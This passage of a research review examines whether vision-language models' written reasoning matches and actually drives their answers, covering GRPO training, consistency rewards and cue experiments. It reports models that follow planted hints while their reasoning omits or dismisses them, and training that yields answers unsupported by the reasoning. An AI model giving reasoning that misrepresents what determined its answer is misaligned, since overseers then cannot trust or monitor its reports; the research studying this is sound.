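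The same study's labels suggest which features of a response are useful to graders. Specific details from the image supported the claims in only 24.1% of the lucky guesses, compared with 88.2% of the responses with sound reasoning. The models corrected themselves about equally often in both groups (37.6% and 37.8%), so a response that revises its own steps isn't more likely to be sound. One judge assigned all the labels, and its overall judgment of the reasoning may have influenced the other labels.

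### When a flaw matters

In another of Bard's responses, the answer did depend on the error. Bard correctly answered 12 to a question about a triangle, but it had misinterpreted the symbols and relationships in the diagram. It used the law of cosines, when the solution required recognising that two sides were equal. The law of cosines is valid for any triangle, but Bard applied it to relationships that the diagram did not show.

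The invented "y=3" label and the misunderstood triangle both came with right answers, but the misunderstood triangle is probably more likely to lead to a wrong answer later. A model that invents the height of a horizontal line will still recognise a constant function, while one that misunderstands the markings on a triangle will probably give a wrong number for a different triangle. The unintended rules in ConceptARC carry a similar risk, since they fit the examples but can fail on a new grid.

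Graders can therefore test a flaw by correcting it and checking whether the argument still leads to the same answer. They can also ask whether the same flaw would give a wrong answer to a slightly different question. This second test is useful because it can expose two errors that cancel each other out, which look harmless if a grader corrects both at once.

These tests concern the written argument, which the model may not have used to choose its answer. When Zhu and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer *GuessBench* without writing any reasoning, its accuracy was 58.6%, slightly higher than the 57.8% it reached with reasoning. It could evidently find most of the answers without the written steps, so an error in those steps may not have affected the answer.

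Uppaal and colleagues tried correcting false descriptions while ThinkLite-VL was still reasoning. A second model checked for false perception steps, and ThinkLite-VL rewrote them before continuing. Results on MMVP depended on which model did the checking.

| Model that looked for errors | False perception steps | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7% | 39.7% |
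| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.1% | 32.0% |

Both removed most of the false descriptions, but answer accuracy rose with one and fell with the other. These changes are small enough that chance may have contributed. Still, a model can describe images much more accurately without answering more questions correctly, as expected if many of the false descriptions had no effect on the answer.

A false description can do harm even when the answer doesn't depend on it. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses a skin disease but describes a second lesion that isn't there. The error doesn't affect someone who needs only the diagnosis, but a doctor who copies the description into the patient's notes records a false finding. Graders should therefore record separately whether the answer depends on the false description and whether a reader might act on it.

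## How training on correct answers affects the match, and attempts to improve it

Many VLMs learn to reason through outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct final answers. This training usually raises accuracy, but several studies have found that after it, the models' final answers contradict their written reasoning more often.

### How GRPO reinforces a response

Most of these studies use a training method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which repeats four steps.

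1. The model writes several responses to the same question, often eight.
2. A program compares each final answer with the reference solution and gives a reward, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Some researchers add a small reward for using the required format.
3. The program calculates each response's advantage, which measures how its reward compares with the rest of the group:

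   advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

4. An update to the model makes every token in a response with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in a response with a negative advantage less likely.

Two limits keep the model from changing too quickly. GRPO gives no further credit for changing a token's probability once the ratio of the new probability to the old one leaves a narrow range. Many versions also penalise the model for drifting far from a reference copy of itself.

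Suppose a model writes four responses to the bar-chart question, where the bars are 12 and 20 and the correct option is (B) 8. Their rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Response | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|
| Reads 12 and 20, computes 8, picks (B) | 1 | +1 |
| Reads 10 and 18, computes 8, picks (B) | 1 | +1 |
| Reads 12 and 20, computes 8, picks (C) | 0 | −1 |
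| Reads 12 and 22, computes 10, picks (C) | 0 | −1 |

The misreading "10 and 18" becomes more likely because a right answer followed it. The correct reading gets almost no net support because it appears once with an advantage of +1 and once with −1. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that a single reward at the end credits every step equally, correct or not. Huang and colleagues argue that penalising sound reasoning pushes a model towards shorter, more hedged explanations, while rewarding faulty reasoning reinforces shortcuts such as a preference for one option letter.

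The problem looks worse in a group of four than it is. Over thousands of responses, a correct reading of the chart should lead to the right answer more often than a misreading does, so it should receive positive advantages more often. GRPO therefore improves the reasoning to the extent that better reasoning makes a right answer more likely. If a model can find the answer without its written steps, the reward has little effect on whether those steps are sound. The reward also has no effect when every answer in a group is right, even if half of the responses misread the chart, because every advantage is then zero.

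*On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026) measured how strongly the reward correlates with the quality of the written steps. The researchers sampled 2,500 responses in each of several training settings and graded image-reading and reasoning separately. The reward correlated more strongly with correct reasoning than with correct image-reading, and reinforcement learning improved reasoning more than image-reading in all four settings.

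In *GRPO-CARE*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about videos of everyday activities, for which they thought GRPO mainly improved perception. Their evidence was examples and maps of the model's attention, which is weaker than grades for thousands of responses. But the tasks also differed, and predicting what someone in a video will do next may depend more on close observation than solving a maths problem does.

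### What happens to consistency during training

Huang and colleagues compared a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on worked examples with the same model after GRPO. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was consistent with the reasoning, and human experts checked 50 responses from each benchmark.

| Consistent responses | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista, model judge | 85.2% | 81.3% |
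| MathVista, human check of 50 | 88% | 82% |
| MMVU (videos), model judge | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| MMVU, human check of 50 | 86% | 82% |

The human checks also show a drop in the match, but they add little evidence for it. In a sample of 50, the drops amount to three responses on MathVista and two on MMVU, which chance could easily produce. The checks better support the judge's overall match rates, since the human figures are within four percentage points of the judge's.

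GRPO raised accuracy on MathVista from 68.0% to 70.4%, but on MMVU the model lost some consistency and its accuracy fell from 61.3% to 60.8%. The same training made the model's answers more stable when the answer options were shuffled, so different measures of the match between reasoning and answer can move in opposite directions.

In *CORA*, Cao and colleagues examined far more responses, about 719,000. They trained four Qwen models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on spatial questions, maths problems and visual puzzles, collected responses from the early, middle and late stages of training, and used GPT-5 to check each one for consistency. Inconsistency persisted throughout training and often grew. It was less common on spatial questions, which a model can often answer directly from the image, than on maths problems and puzzles, which take several steps.

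Consistency can also hold steady early in training and worsen later. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,500 questions from five benchmarks. About 5% of its responses were inconsistent before training and 6% after 60 training steps, but 19% were inconsistent after 140.

| | Before training | After outcome-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 49.0% | 53.6% |
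| Right answers that the reasoning supports | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| Right answers that the reasoning does not support | 1.7% | 6.2% |

The net accuracy gain of 4.6 points came almost entirely from answers that the reasoning did not support. The share of responses whose answer was correct and matched the reasoning peaked at about 51% between steps 20 and 30, so stopping training then would have given slightly lower accuracy but better-supported answers.

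Inconsistency rose from 5.9% to 20.4% on multiple-choice questions and from 1.8% to 14.7% on open questions, so answer options don't fully explain the rise. In the inconsistent responses to open questions, the model typically derived one result and then gave a different number without a new calculation.

The training questions seem to matter a great deal. The researchers also trained the model on GSM8K, a set of text-only school maths problems, and tested it on the same image benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 49.1% to 52.0%, while inconsistency fell from 5.0% to 3.4%. This is probably because a model can rarely get an arithmetic problem right without calculating the answer, so rewarding correct answers usually rewards sound steps too. But the two datasets differ in more than the presence of images, and inconsistency varies between runs. The image-trained model in this comparison ended with 8.2%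 inconsistent responses, compared with 19% in the main experiment.

Other studies found higher rates of mismatch after outcome-based training. Chen and colleagues reported that only 57.9% of responses about videos were consistent. *Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) found contradictions in 26.1% of a trained model's responses to spatial questions, although the paper's abstract gives 24.5%. That model's accuracy was 65.2%, only one percentage point above that of the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

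Chen and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the reference copy contributes to the problem. Reasoning is usually much longer than the answer, so the penalty restricts it more. The reasoning then stays close to what the model wrote before training while the answer changes. In one of their examples, the trained model's early steps resembled the original model's. Its reasoning suggested moving a ball to a golf tee, but its answer was to hit the ball with a club.

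### Whether the reasoning or the answer is right when they disagree

Cao and colleagues found that when the reasoning and the answer disagreed, the answer was more often right, but Huang and colleagues found mostly the reverse for Video-R1-7B.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the two studies classified responses. Huang and colleagues assessed whether the reasoning was correct, while Cao and colleagues identified what it concluded and counted a response as inconsistent if GPT-5 could find no conclusion. Such a response has no conclusion to compare with the reference solution, so only its answer can be right. Including these responses biases the comparison in favour of the answer.

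Missing conclusions probably also explain why the smallest model, Qwen2-VL-2B, had such high inconsistency rates. After ordinary GRPO, 100% of its responses on PuzzleVQA and 96.6% on AlgoPuzzleVQA, a harder set of puzzles, counted as inconsistent. A model that picked its final answer at random would still sometimes match the option chosen in its reasoning, so a rate of 100% is hard to explain by contradictions alone. The labelling instructions for the puzzle responses included a warning that the reasoning was often short and might not name an option.

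Training may also have widened the difference between the tasks. Cao and colleagues generated their puzzle training set with the same code that produced PuzzleVQA. After thousands of similar puzzles, a model may recognise the missing colour or number without working through the steps it writes. It has fewer chances to do this on MMVU's expert-level questions.

The published figures make it possible to compare how often inconsistent and consistent responses had right answers.

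| Study and test | Inconsistent responses | Right answers among inconsistent responses | Right answers among consistent responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CORA*, PuzzleVQA | 16.5% | 78% | 75% |
| *Prioritizing the Best*, five benchmarks | 19.2% | 32% | 59% |

Both rows describe Qwen2.5-VL-7B after outcome-based training. On PuzzleVQA, an answer was about as likely to be right whether or not the reasoning supported it, as one would expect if the model had another way to find the answer. On the five benchmarks, an answer that was inconsistent with the reasoning was probably wrong.

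The second row is closer to Huang's result but doesn't confirm it, because when an inconsistent response has a wrong answer, its reasoning may have reached a different wrong answer. To settle the disagreement, researchers would have to compare the conclusion of the reasoning with the reference solution in each inconsistent response, report missing conclusions separately, and test the same models on both kinds of task.

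### Rewarding answers that survive a shuffle

Huang and colleagues tried to improve consistency with ACRE, which builds the option-shuffling test into training. It adds a reward that depends on the model's answers before and after the shuffle. The table leaves out the separate rewards for format and length.

| First answer | Answer after shuffling | Reward for the first answer | Extra reward | Total |
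|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wrong | Different wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The biggest change from ordinary GRPO is in the third row. Reasoning that leads to the right option on the second attempt earns 0.9 instead of nothing, so the model is penalized less when sound reasoning is followed by a wrong choice. A right answer that changes after the shuffle loses only 0.1. This difference matters most when every first answer in a group is right, because dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies it.

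ACRE recovered the consistency lost under ordinary GRPO and added a little more on MathVista. Consistency on MathVista was 85.2% before reinforcement learning, 81.3% after GRPO and 87.5% after ACRE. On MMVU, it was 82.3% before reinforcement learning and 82.8% after ACRE. In the human checks of 50 responses from each benchmark, 90% were consistent on MathVista and 86% on MMVU.

Average accuracy was 2.2 points higher than with GRPO on three video benchmarks and 1.5 points higher on two maths benchmarks. The largest gain was on MMVU, from 60.8% to 65.6%, but this is probably optimistic because the researchers chose the combination of extra reward sizes that scored best on MMVU. In one comparison, the second answer increased training time by 24%, from 4.5 to 5.6 GPU hours. The method works only for multiple-choice questions.

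### Rewarding consistency directly

*CORA* uses a separate reward for consistency, which also works for open questions. Cao and colleagues trained a small text classifier on 80% of a set of about 90,000 of the responses that GPT-5 had labelled. The classifier uses the question, reasoning and answer to estimate the probability that the reasoning supports the answer. On the other 20%, it was right 97% of the time for puzzles, 89% for spatial questions and 81% for maths. It missed about a quarter of the inconsistent maths responses.

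When the researchers added this probability to the answer reward, consistency determined most of the advantage late in training, because the responses in a group often had equally good answers but different consistency scores. They therefore calculated one advantage for the task (a right answer in the required format) and another for consistency, then combined them with a smaller weight on consistency. Adding the rewards together instead reduced inconsistency on PuzzleVQA further, to 0.55%, but accuracy was lower on all five benchmarks.

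| Model and test | Inconsistency, GRPO | Inconsistency, *CORA* | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, *CORA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, PuzzleVQA | 16.29% | 3.37% | 76.10% | 76.60% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MathVista | 9.89% | 6.48% | 67.90% | 69.30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, MathVista | 10.05% | 15.08% | 59.40% | 61.30% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, MathVision | 46.96% | 54.78% | 15.36% | 11.71% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, PuzzleVQA | 100% | 99.90% | 51.10% | 63.35% |

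*CORA* reduced inconsistency for both 7-billion-parameter models on every benchmark, but results for the smaller models were mixed. Cao and colleagues suggest that small models often write incomplete or empty reasoning, which leaves little for the consistency reward to assess.

The last row also complicates their claim that better consistency is associated with better accuracy. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy on the puzzles rose 12 percentage points after *CORA*, but almost none of its reasoning supported its answers, so better-supported answers can't explain the improvement. The 3-billion-parameter model also became more accurate on MathVista while contradicting itself more often.

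### Rewarding the steps

A reward can also depend on what the reasoning contains. In *AutoRubric*, Jia and colleagues built checklists for training questions from the model's own correct responses. A lightly trained version of the model wrote eight responses to each question, and the researchers kept those with correct answers. If more than three remained, a text-only language model identified the steps they shared and turned them into criteria. This produced checklists for 26,144 of the 38,870 training questions, with an average of 3.5 criteria each.

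During training, a model judge calculated the share of criteria that each response met. The total reward was a weighted average of this share and the answer reward:

reward = λ × answer reward + (1 − λ) × share of criteria met

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the criteria for the bar chart are a height of 12 for A, a height of 20 for B and a difference of 8. A fully correct response earns 1. A response that misreads the bars as 10 and 18 but still picks the correct answer, (B), earns 0.67 because it meets only the difference criterion. A response that reads both bars correctly and computes 8 but picks (C) earns 0.5. Unlike ordinary GRPO, this reward distinguishes the two responses that picked (B) and gives partial credit for correct reasoning before a wrong answer.

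*Prioritizing the Best* uses a ranking instead of a checklist. For each question, a judge ranks all the responses with correct answers by the quality of their reasoning. Responses near the top gain some reward and those near the bottom lose some, while responses with wrong answers still get none. The two studies used the same original model and the same five benchmarks, though their test samples differed.

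| Study | Reward | Right answers | Right and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoRubric* | Answer only | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| *AutoRubric* | Answer and a judge without a checklist | 53.1% | 49.4% |
| *AutoRubric* | Answer and checklist | 55.3% | 53.2% |
| *Prioritizing the Best* | Answer only | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| *Prioritizing the Best* | Answer and a model that scores each step | 49.1% | 46.8% |
| *Prioritizing the Best* | Answer and a judge that scores each response | 53.8% | 52.3% |
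| *Prioritizing the Best* | Answer and ranking | 55.9% | 54.7% |

The checklist and the ranking improved consistency much more than accuracy. The judge made each *AutoRubric* training step take about 40% longer. The model that scored each step kept inconsistency from rising much but lowered accuracy. The researchers suggest that this model performed poorly on responses unlike those in its training data.

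A checklist can also preserve a shared mistake. If most of the successful responses misread the bars as 10 and 18, those values could become criteria, and a correct reading would lose reward. The text-only model that wrote the checklists had instructions to verify calculations, but it couldn't compare the readings with the chart. Two graduate students gave 100 checklists an average score of 4.18 out of 5, so most were probably reasonable. Questions that the model rarely answered correctly received no checklist, although guidance may help most on those questions.

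Other methods check more directly whether the model reads the image correctly. *More Than the Final Answer* (Just, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trained perception and reasoning separately. For perception, a VLM scored whether the model's image descriptions were true and contained enough information to answer the question. For reasoning, the model was trained on text-only examples of careful step-by-step logic. Average accuracy rose from 63.3% for the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 68.8%, which was also higher than with ordinary outcome-based training. Accuracy doesn't measure how well the reasoning matches the answer, but this method does reward a true description even when the final answer is wrong.

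*Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) rewards a correct answer only if the model first passes a perception check. In this check, the model answers simple factual questions about the visual details needed for the problem. For the bar chart, the questions might cover the heights of A and B. A model that answered 10 and 18 would then get no reward for picking (B). A model could still pass the check and misread the chart later in its reasoning, since its check answers and its reasoning are separate pieces of text.

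### What a consistency reward can miss

A reward for consistency alone would give full marks to a response that reads the bars as 12 and 22, computes 10 and picks (C), because its reasoning and answer agree even though both are wrong. ACRE gives a small reward for this kind of agreement, with 0.3 for a wrong answer that stays the same after the shuffle. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy on MMVU was 65.6% with this reward, 64.3% without it and 62.9% when they raised it to 0.5. They suggest that a small reward for agreement stabilises training, although differences this small could be due to chance.

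Cao and colleagues observed a similar problem when they used GPT-4o-mini instead of their classifier to provide the consistency reward. On CVBench, a test of spatial perception, inconsistency fell from 7.4% to 6.0%, so the model would have seemed better by that measure alone. But accuracy fell from 78.2% to 75.3%, and the share of responses that were consistent but wrong rose from 19.0% to 22.1%.

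The paper's own method also increased the share of MathVision responses that were consistent but wrong, from 30.2% to 53.8%, and the share that were consistent and right, from 9.1% to 15.5%. These figures need caution because they imply that 61% of responses were inconsistent before the method was applied, while the paper's main results give 15.8%. The 61% may include responses with no readable reasoning or answer, which the main results exclude. If so, part of the increase in consistent but wrong responses came from the model finishing more of its responses.

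Some researchers give the consistency reward only to responses with right answers, so that a model can't earn it with coherent wrong answers. In *GRPO-CARE*, Chen and colleagues give correct responses a bonus when a slowly changing copy of the model assigns the right answer an especially high probability given the reasoning. Consistency rose by 24.5%, apparently meaning percentage points, which would bring it to about 82%. Kancheti and colleagues restrict their consistency reward in the same way.

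This restriction doesn't help when faulty reasoning leads to the right answer. The response that reads the bars as 10 and 18 and picks (B) has the right answer and is consistent, so it earns the full reward. Catching its error requires a check against the image, so Kancheti and colleagues had a VLM check each sentence that described the image. They also checked any image regions marked by the model being trained against the correct ones. They set minimum levels for consistency and for the accuracy of the descriptions. During training, the weight on each requirement rose while the model fell short of it and dropped once the model met it. Inconsistency fell to 1.7%, the descriptions became more accurate, and answer accuracy was higher than with ordinary GRPO.

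A model can also become consistent by changing its reasoning to fit an answer it would have given anyway. On PuzzleVQA, *CORA* reduced the share of correct but inconsistent responses from 12.9% to 2.9% and increased the share of correct and consistent ones from 62.6% to 73.6%, while accuracy barely changed. The model may have learned to reach answers through reasoning that it had previously found by other means, or it may have learned only to write conclusions that matched its answers.

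One of Cao's examples looks more like the second. The model was asked whether a traffic cone or a trailer was closer to the camera, and the correct answer was the cone. Before *CORA*, the model wrote that the cone was near the bottom edge of the image and looked smaller than the trailer. It concluded that the trailer was closer, but its final answer was the cone. After *CORA*, it made the same observations about the cone but concluded that its "size and position" suggested it was closer. Being near the bottom of a photograph can be evidence that an object is close, but looking smaller is not. The new response is consistent and its answer is right, but it uses the cone's small size to support the opposite of its earlier conclusion.

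## Testing whether the written reasoning influenced the answer

A model's written reasoning can be correct and support its answer without having influenced it. For example, a model may work out 8 from the bar chart but pick (B), the option for 8, only because it has an asterisk beside it. High agreement between reasoning and answers can't rule this out. With text input, nearly all of o3's ConceptARC grids followed the rules it stated, but o3 may not have used those rules to produce the grids.

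To find out what influenced an answer, researchers have to change something and compare the results. Some change the input, for instance by adding the asterisk, and check whether the reasoning mentions the change when it affects the answer. Others change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes with it. The first method can't show that the reasoning influenced the answer. An explanation that a model writes after its answer may correctly name the asterisk as the cause, but it comes too late to have any effect.

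### Adding a cue to the question

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested 12 VLMs on 100 questions about which of two objects was closer to the camera. They wrote two versions of each question that differed only in a cue. If the correct answer was (A), for example, a hint in one version suggested (A) and a hint in the other suggested (B). The accuracy gap measures how much the cue matters:

accuracy gap = accuracy with helpful cues − accuracy with misleading cues

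A model that got 90% of questions right with helpful cues and 60% with misleading ones would have a gap of 30 percentage points. The researchers examined the reasoning only where the gap was statistically significant. In those tests, they took the pairs that a model got right with the helpful cue and wrong with the misleading one, and calculated how often the model mentioned the cue. Some answers change by chance, so the cue may not have caused the change in a few of these pairs. The number of pairs that changed in the opposite direction, wrong with the helpful cue and right with the misleading one, shows roughly how many.

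GPT-4.1 then gave each piece of reasoning one of three labels:

- **Relied:** the reasoning gives the cue as at least part of the reason for the answer.
- **Discarded:** the reasoning mentions the cue but treats it as irrelevant.
- **Unmentioned:** the reasoning never refers to the cue.

The researchers counted reasoning as faithful only if it was labeled "relied." Reasoning labeled "discarded" is more misleading than reasoning that never mentions the cue, because it dismisses a cue that the answer followed.

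The text cues were a written hint, asterisks around an option and a change in the order of the options. The image cues were a hint written on the image, a thicker box around one object and a change in which object was on the left. Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning, such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5, mentioned cues much more often than the other models, which hardly ever did. But they mentioned image cues less often than text cues, and almost never mentioned the box or the left-right position. They were also more likely to mention a cue when it pointed to the wrong answer.

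The models did not mention the cue more often after being shown worked examples in which it always marked the correct answer. The researchers suspect that models mention cues that would sound like reasonable grounds for an answer, such as a hint, but not cues like a thick line around an object.

They found a similar contrast with cues that occur naturally in photographs. When models classified birds as water birds or land birds, their reasoning described using the background in 41% to 94% of responses, depending on the model. When they judged whether celebrities had blond hair, almost none described using gender, although most were less accurate for blond men and for women who weren't blond. These questions had no matched pairs, so the researchers couldn't identify which individual answers gender had changed. The accuracy gap was at most 10 points for hair colour, compared with up to 64 for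 birds, so many of the hair-colour responses may have left out gender because it hadn't influenced them.

### Answers that switch to the cue

In some responses, the reasoning leads towards the right answer, but the final answer switches to the one the cue suggests. Balasubramanian and colleagues found this more often with misleading cues than with helpful ones, so a sudden change of answer is a useful warning of a cue's influence when the reasoning doesn't mention the cue. These switches were less common with image cues, which are also mentioned least often in the reasoning, so the influence of image cues is the hardest to detect this way.

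*Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking. The task was to find the length of a tangent to a circle, and the prompt included a claim that a Stanford professor had chosen option C, which was 6. The model calculated 2√3, which was option D. It noted the disagreement, rechecked its work and got 2√3 again. It then wrote that it had to follow the professor and answered C.

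A reader can see what happened in that response. This is harder in another response, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B calculated an angle of 55°, noted that this matched no option and picked 90°. The prompt had suggested 90°, but the reasoning never mentioned this hint. A model judge looking for signs of the hint concluded that it had no influence. Another judge, asked whether the model had relied on the image or on text, noticed that the answer contradicted the calculation.

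The researchers put each maths problem entirely inside an image and added the hint as text. They sampled ten responses with the hint and ten without it, then compared how often the model chose the suggested answer. Most hints made the model choose that answer more often. In the longer reasoning of models trained to reason, the judges could often find explicit mentions of the hint, but had more trouble telling whether the model had relied on the image or the text. Reasoning that uses the hint can still give the impression that the answer came from the diagram.

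### Mentioning a cue and resisting it

*Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) used images of coloured polygons to test whether a model is more likely to reject a misleading cue if it mentions the cue. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly said that an eight-sided polygon was purple. When marks on the image indicated the option "red", the model said the polygon was red and did not mention the marks.

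The researchers selected 50 scenes that this model answered correctly without any cue. They tested it on each scene with a misleading image cue, then added a text cue pointing to the same wrong answer. An error is "silent" below if the model followed the cue without mentioning any cue. The table also includes results for two other models, each on the scenes it had answered correctly without cues.

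| Model and cues | Followed, mentioned a cue | Followed, silent | Resisted, mentioned a cue | Resisted, mentioned no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, image cue | 4 | 40 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, image and text cues | 43 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, image cue | 6 | 2 | 26 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, image and text cues | 24 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Gemma3-4B, image cue | 8 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Gemma3-4B, image and text cues | 5 | 11 | 0 | 2 |

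Adding the text cue raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's cue-following errors from 44 to 49, while its silent errors fell from 40 to 6. Silent errors can become less common in two ways, as this formula shows:

silent errors = cue-following errors × share that mention no cue

Silent errors could become rarer because the model follows the cue less often, or because it follows the cue just as often but mentions it more. Here the model followed the cues slightly more often and mentioned them much more, so counting only silent errors would have shown a large improvement.

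The reasoning mentioned a cue more often when both were present, but usually only the text cue. Of the 49 errors with both cues, 35 mentioned only the text cue, three mentioned only the image cue, five mentioned both and six mentioned neither. The image cue was missing from the reasoning behind 41 errors, almost the same as the 40 when it was the only cue.

Mentioning a cue did not indicate whether Qwen3.5-9B had resisted it. With both cues present, the model mentioned at least one in all 48 responses, but followed them in 24 and resisted them in 24. Rahimiakbar and colleagues counted any explicit reference to a cue, including a rejection, so we can't tell from their results what would happen if a model mentioned cues only when rejecting them.

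The researchers describe their main result as a counterexample, not a general rule. Adding the text cue made the combined suggestion both stronger and easier to mention, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. They chose the main comparison after collecting the data. The 95% interval for the increase in errors was 2 to 18 percentage points, but it included zero after they corrected for all their comparisons. The fall in silent errors was much larger, with an interval of 56 to 80 points. Results varied by model and task. Gemma3-4B made more silent errors with both cues, and on photographs with recoloured objects, all four models tested made more errors of both kinds.

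The models were also asked directly to give visual evidence and mention any cues. On 40 polygon scenes, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's silent errors fell from six to none, but it still followed the cues in 39 scenes. On 65 recoloured photographs, its cue-following errors rose from 54 to 62. Telling the model that a suggestion might be wrong also reduced silent errors on the polygons, from 39 to 5, but cue-following errors stayed at 43 out of 49.

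More recent commercial models also follow cues, sometimes without mentioning them. On questions about artistic style and visual similarity, a model listed as gpt-6-luna followed the cues in 19 of 22 cases and mentioned them in none. On the polygons, gemini-3.5-flash-lite followed them in 20 of 42 cases and mentioned a cue every time. The tasks differed and the samples were small, so these results can't be used to rank the models.

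### Removing an object from the image

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) measures the influence of something already in the image, whereas cue experiments measure the influence of something irrelevant that researchers added. The researchers used an image editor to remove one object, such as a backpack, and gave eight open VLMs the original and edited images. They then measured how much the answer probabilities changed and compared this with whether either explanation mentioned the object.

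To measure the change, the researchers added up the absolute differences in the probabilities of all the options and halved the total. If removing the backpack changed the probabilities of three options from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the result would be 0.3. Faithful explanations should mention the object more often when this number is large. They measured this with a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

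| When the model wrote the explanation | Everyday knowledge questions (A-OKVQA) | Whether a statement fits an image (SNLI-VE) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.200 | 0.129 |
| After the answer | 0.303 | 0.264 |

All the correlations were weak, but on both datasets every model better identified the objects that mattered when it explained its answer afterwards than when it reasoned first. These later explanations could not have affected the answer, so an explanation can report what influenced an answer without having influenced it.

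Part of the difference may come from the measurement. In a test with Qwen3.5-9B, 500 images also went through the editor with instructions to leave the content alone. When the model reasoned first, the average change was 0.079, compared with 0.138 when the editor removed an object. When the model answered first, the changes were 0.035 and 0.096. So more than half of the change in the reasoning-first condition could occur without removing anything, perhaps because a slightly different image led to different reasoning. Changes unrelated to the object would weaken the correlation even if the explanations were equally good.

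The study also shows how an easy test can make models look faithful. A simpler score counted a failure only if removing the object changed the model's top answer and the explanation didn't mention the object. Most edits didn't change the top answer, so they couldn't count as failures, and this kept average scores between 0.895 and 0.951.

### Replacing the reasoning

If a model bases its answer on its reasoning, replacing the reasoning with something irrelevant should make its answers worse. Yamaguchi, Nishida and Chijiwa tested this in *Rationale-Enhanced Decoding for Multi-modal Chain-of-Thought* on GQA, a set of questions about photographs. They had Google's Gemma-3 models write a rationale for each question, then answer with either that rationale or one written for a different image and question.

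| What the model received with the question | Gemma-3-4B accuracy | Gemma-3-12B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 40.00% | 45.34% |
| Image and its own rationale | 41.08% | 41.76% |
| Image and an irrelevant rationale | 41.88% | 41.75% |
| Its own rationale, no image | 40.15% | 37.87% |
| An irrelevant rationale, no image | 7.40% | 16.21% |

Without the image, the irrelevant rationale cut the larger model's accuracy by more than half, so the model was able to use the rationale. When the image was present, though, its accuracy was practically the same with either rationale.

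Some individual answers may have changed, because gains and losses could cancel out in these figures. Still, a model that depended heavily on relevant rationales should lose accuracy overall when given irrelevant ones. The rationales did have some effect, since the larger model did better without one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a bigger loss in a version of the test where the rationale was a structured list of objects and relationships. It scored 60.88% with no rationale, 46.69% with its own and 51.76% with an irrelevant one.

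Yamaguchi and colleagues then made the answer depend on the rationale by changing how the model chose each token. Their method calculates one set of probabilities from the image and question and another from the rationale and question, then multiplies them:

combined score = probability given the image × (probability given the rationale)^λ

λ controls how much the rationale counts. With this method and structured rationales, Gemma-3-12B scored 47.50% with its own rationale, 50.04% with a better one from GPT-4 and 43.29% with an irrelevant one. The rationale now influenced the answer because the researchers had built that influence into the calculation, so a wrong rationale would have influenced it too.

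A change in the answer doesn't show which part of the reasoning caused it. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues, placing different text before its answer while keeping the cues in the input throughout.

| Text before the answer | Right answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Reasoning the model wrote with the cues present | 3 |
| Reasoning it wrote without the cues | 30 |
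| Only the answer it gave without the cues | 38 |
| Reasoning it wrote without the cues, with the answer taken out | 1 |

Replacing the cued reasoning with the clean reasoning changed 37 answers, 27 of them from wrong to right. The model seems to have copied the answer that the text named rather than followed the reasoning. A bare suggestion of the answer worked even better, and the reasoning barely helped once the researchers removed the answer from it.

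The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the edit left mostly general strategy and few observations about the photograph. Reasoning that described the object's true colour without naming an option might have helped more. The experiment also covers only one model and one task.

### Starting the reasoning with a false statement

Zhao and colleagues planted a false statement at the start of the reasoning instead of replacing all of it. They tested five models that other developers had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. Accuracy fell substantially, so the planted text influenced many answers. It fell less when the researchers followed the false statement with "But I think", a phrase that could lead the model to contradict it.

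Many of the answers that stayed correct followed reasoning that still asserted the false statement. The models that kept the most accuracy also had reasoning and answers that disagreed most often, even in ordinary responses with no false beginning. They seem to have resisted the false statement by ignoring the written reasoning rather than correcting it.

The researchers found more evidence for this in the probabilities the models gave the correct option before any interference. For SpaceR, one of the five models, this probability predicted very well which answers would survive. The model apparently kept an answer it was already confident in, regardless of its reasoning. For Vision-R1, the initial probability was a much poorer predictor, and the false beginning often reduced the probability of the correct option to nearly zero. Vision-R1's answers depended more on its reasoning, which also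 made them easier to corrupt.

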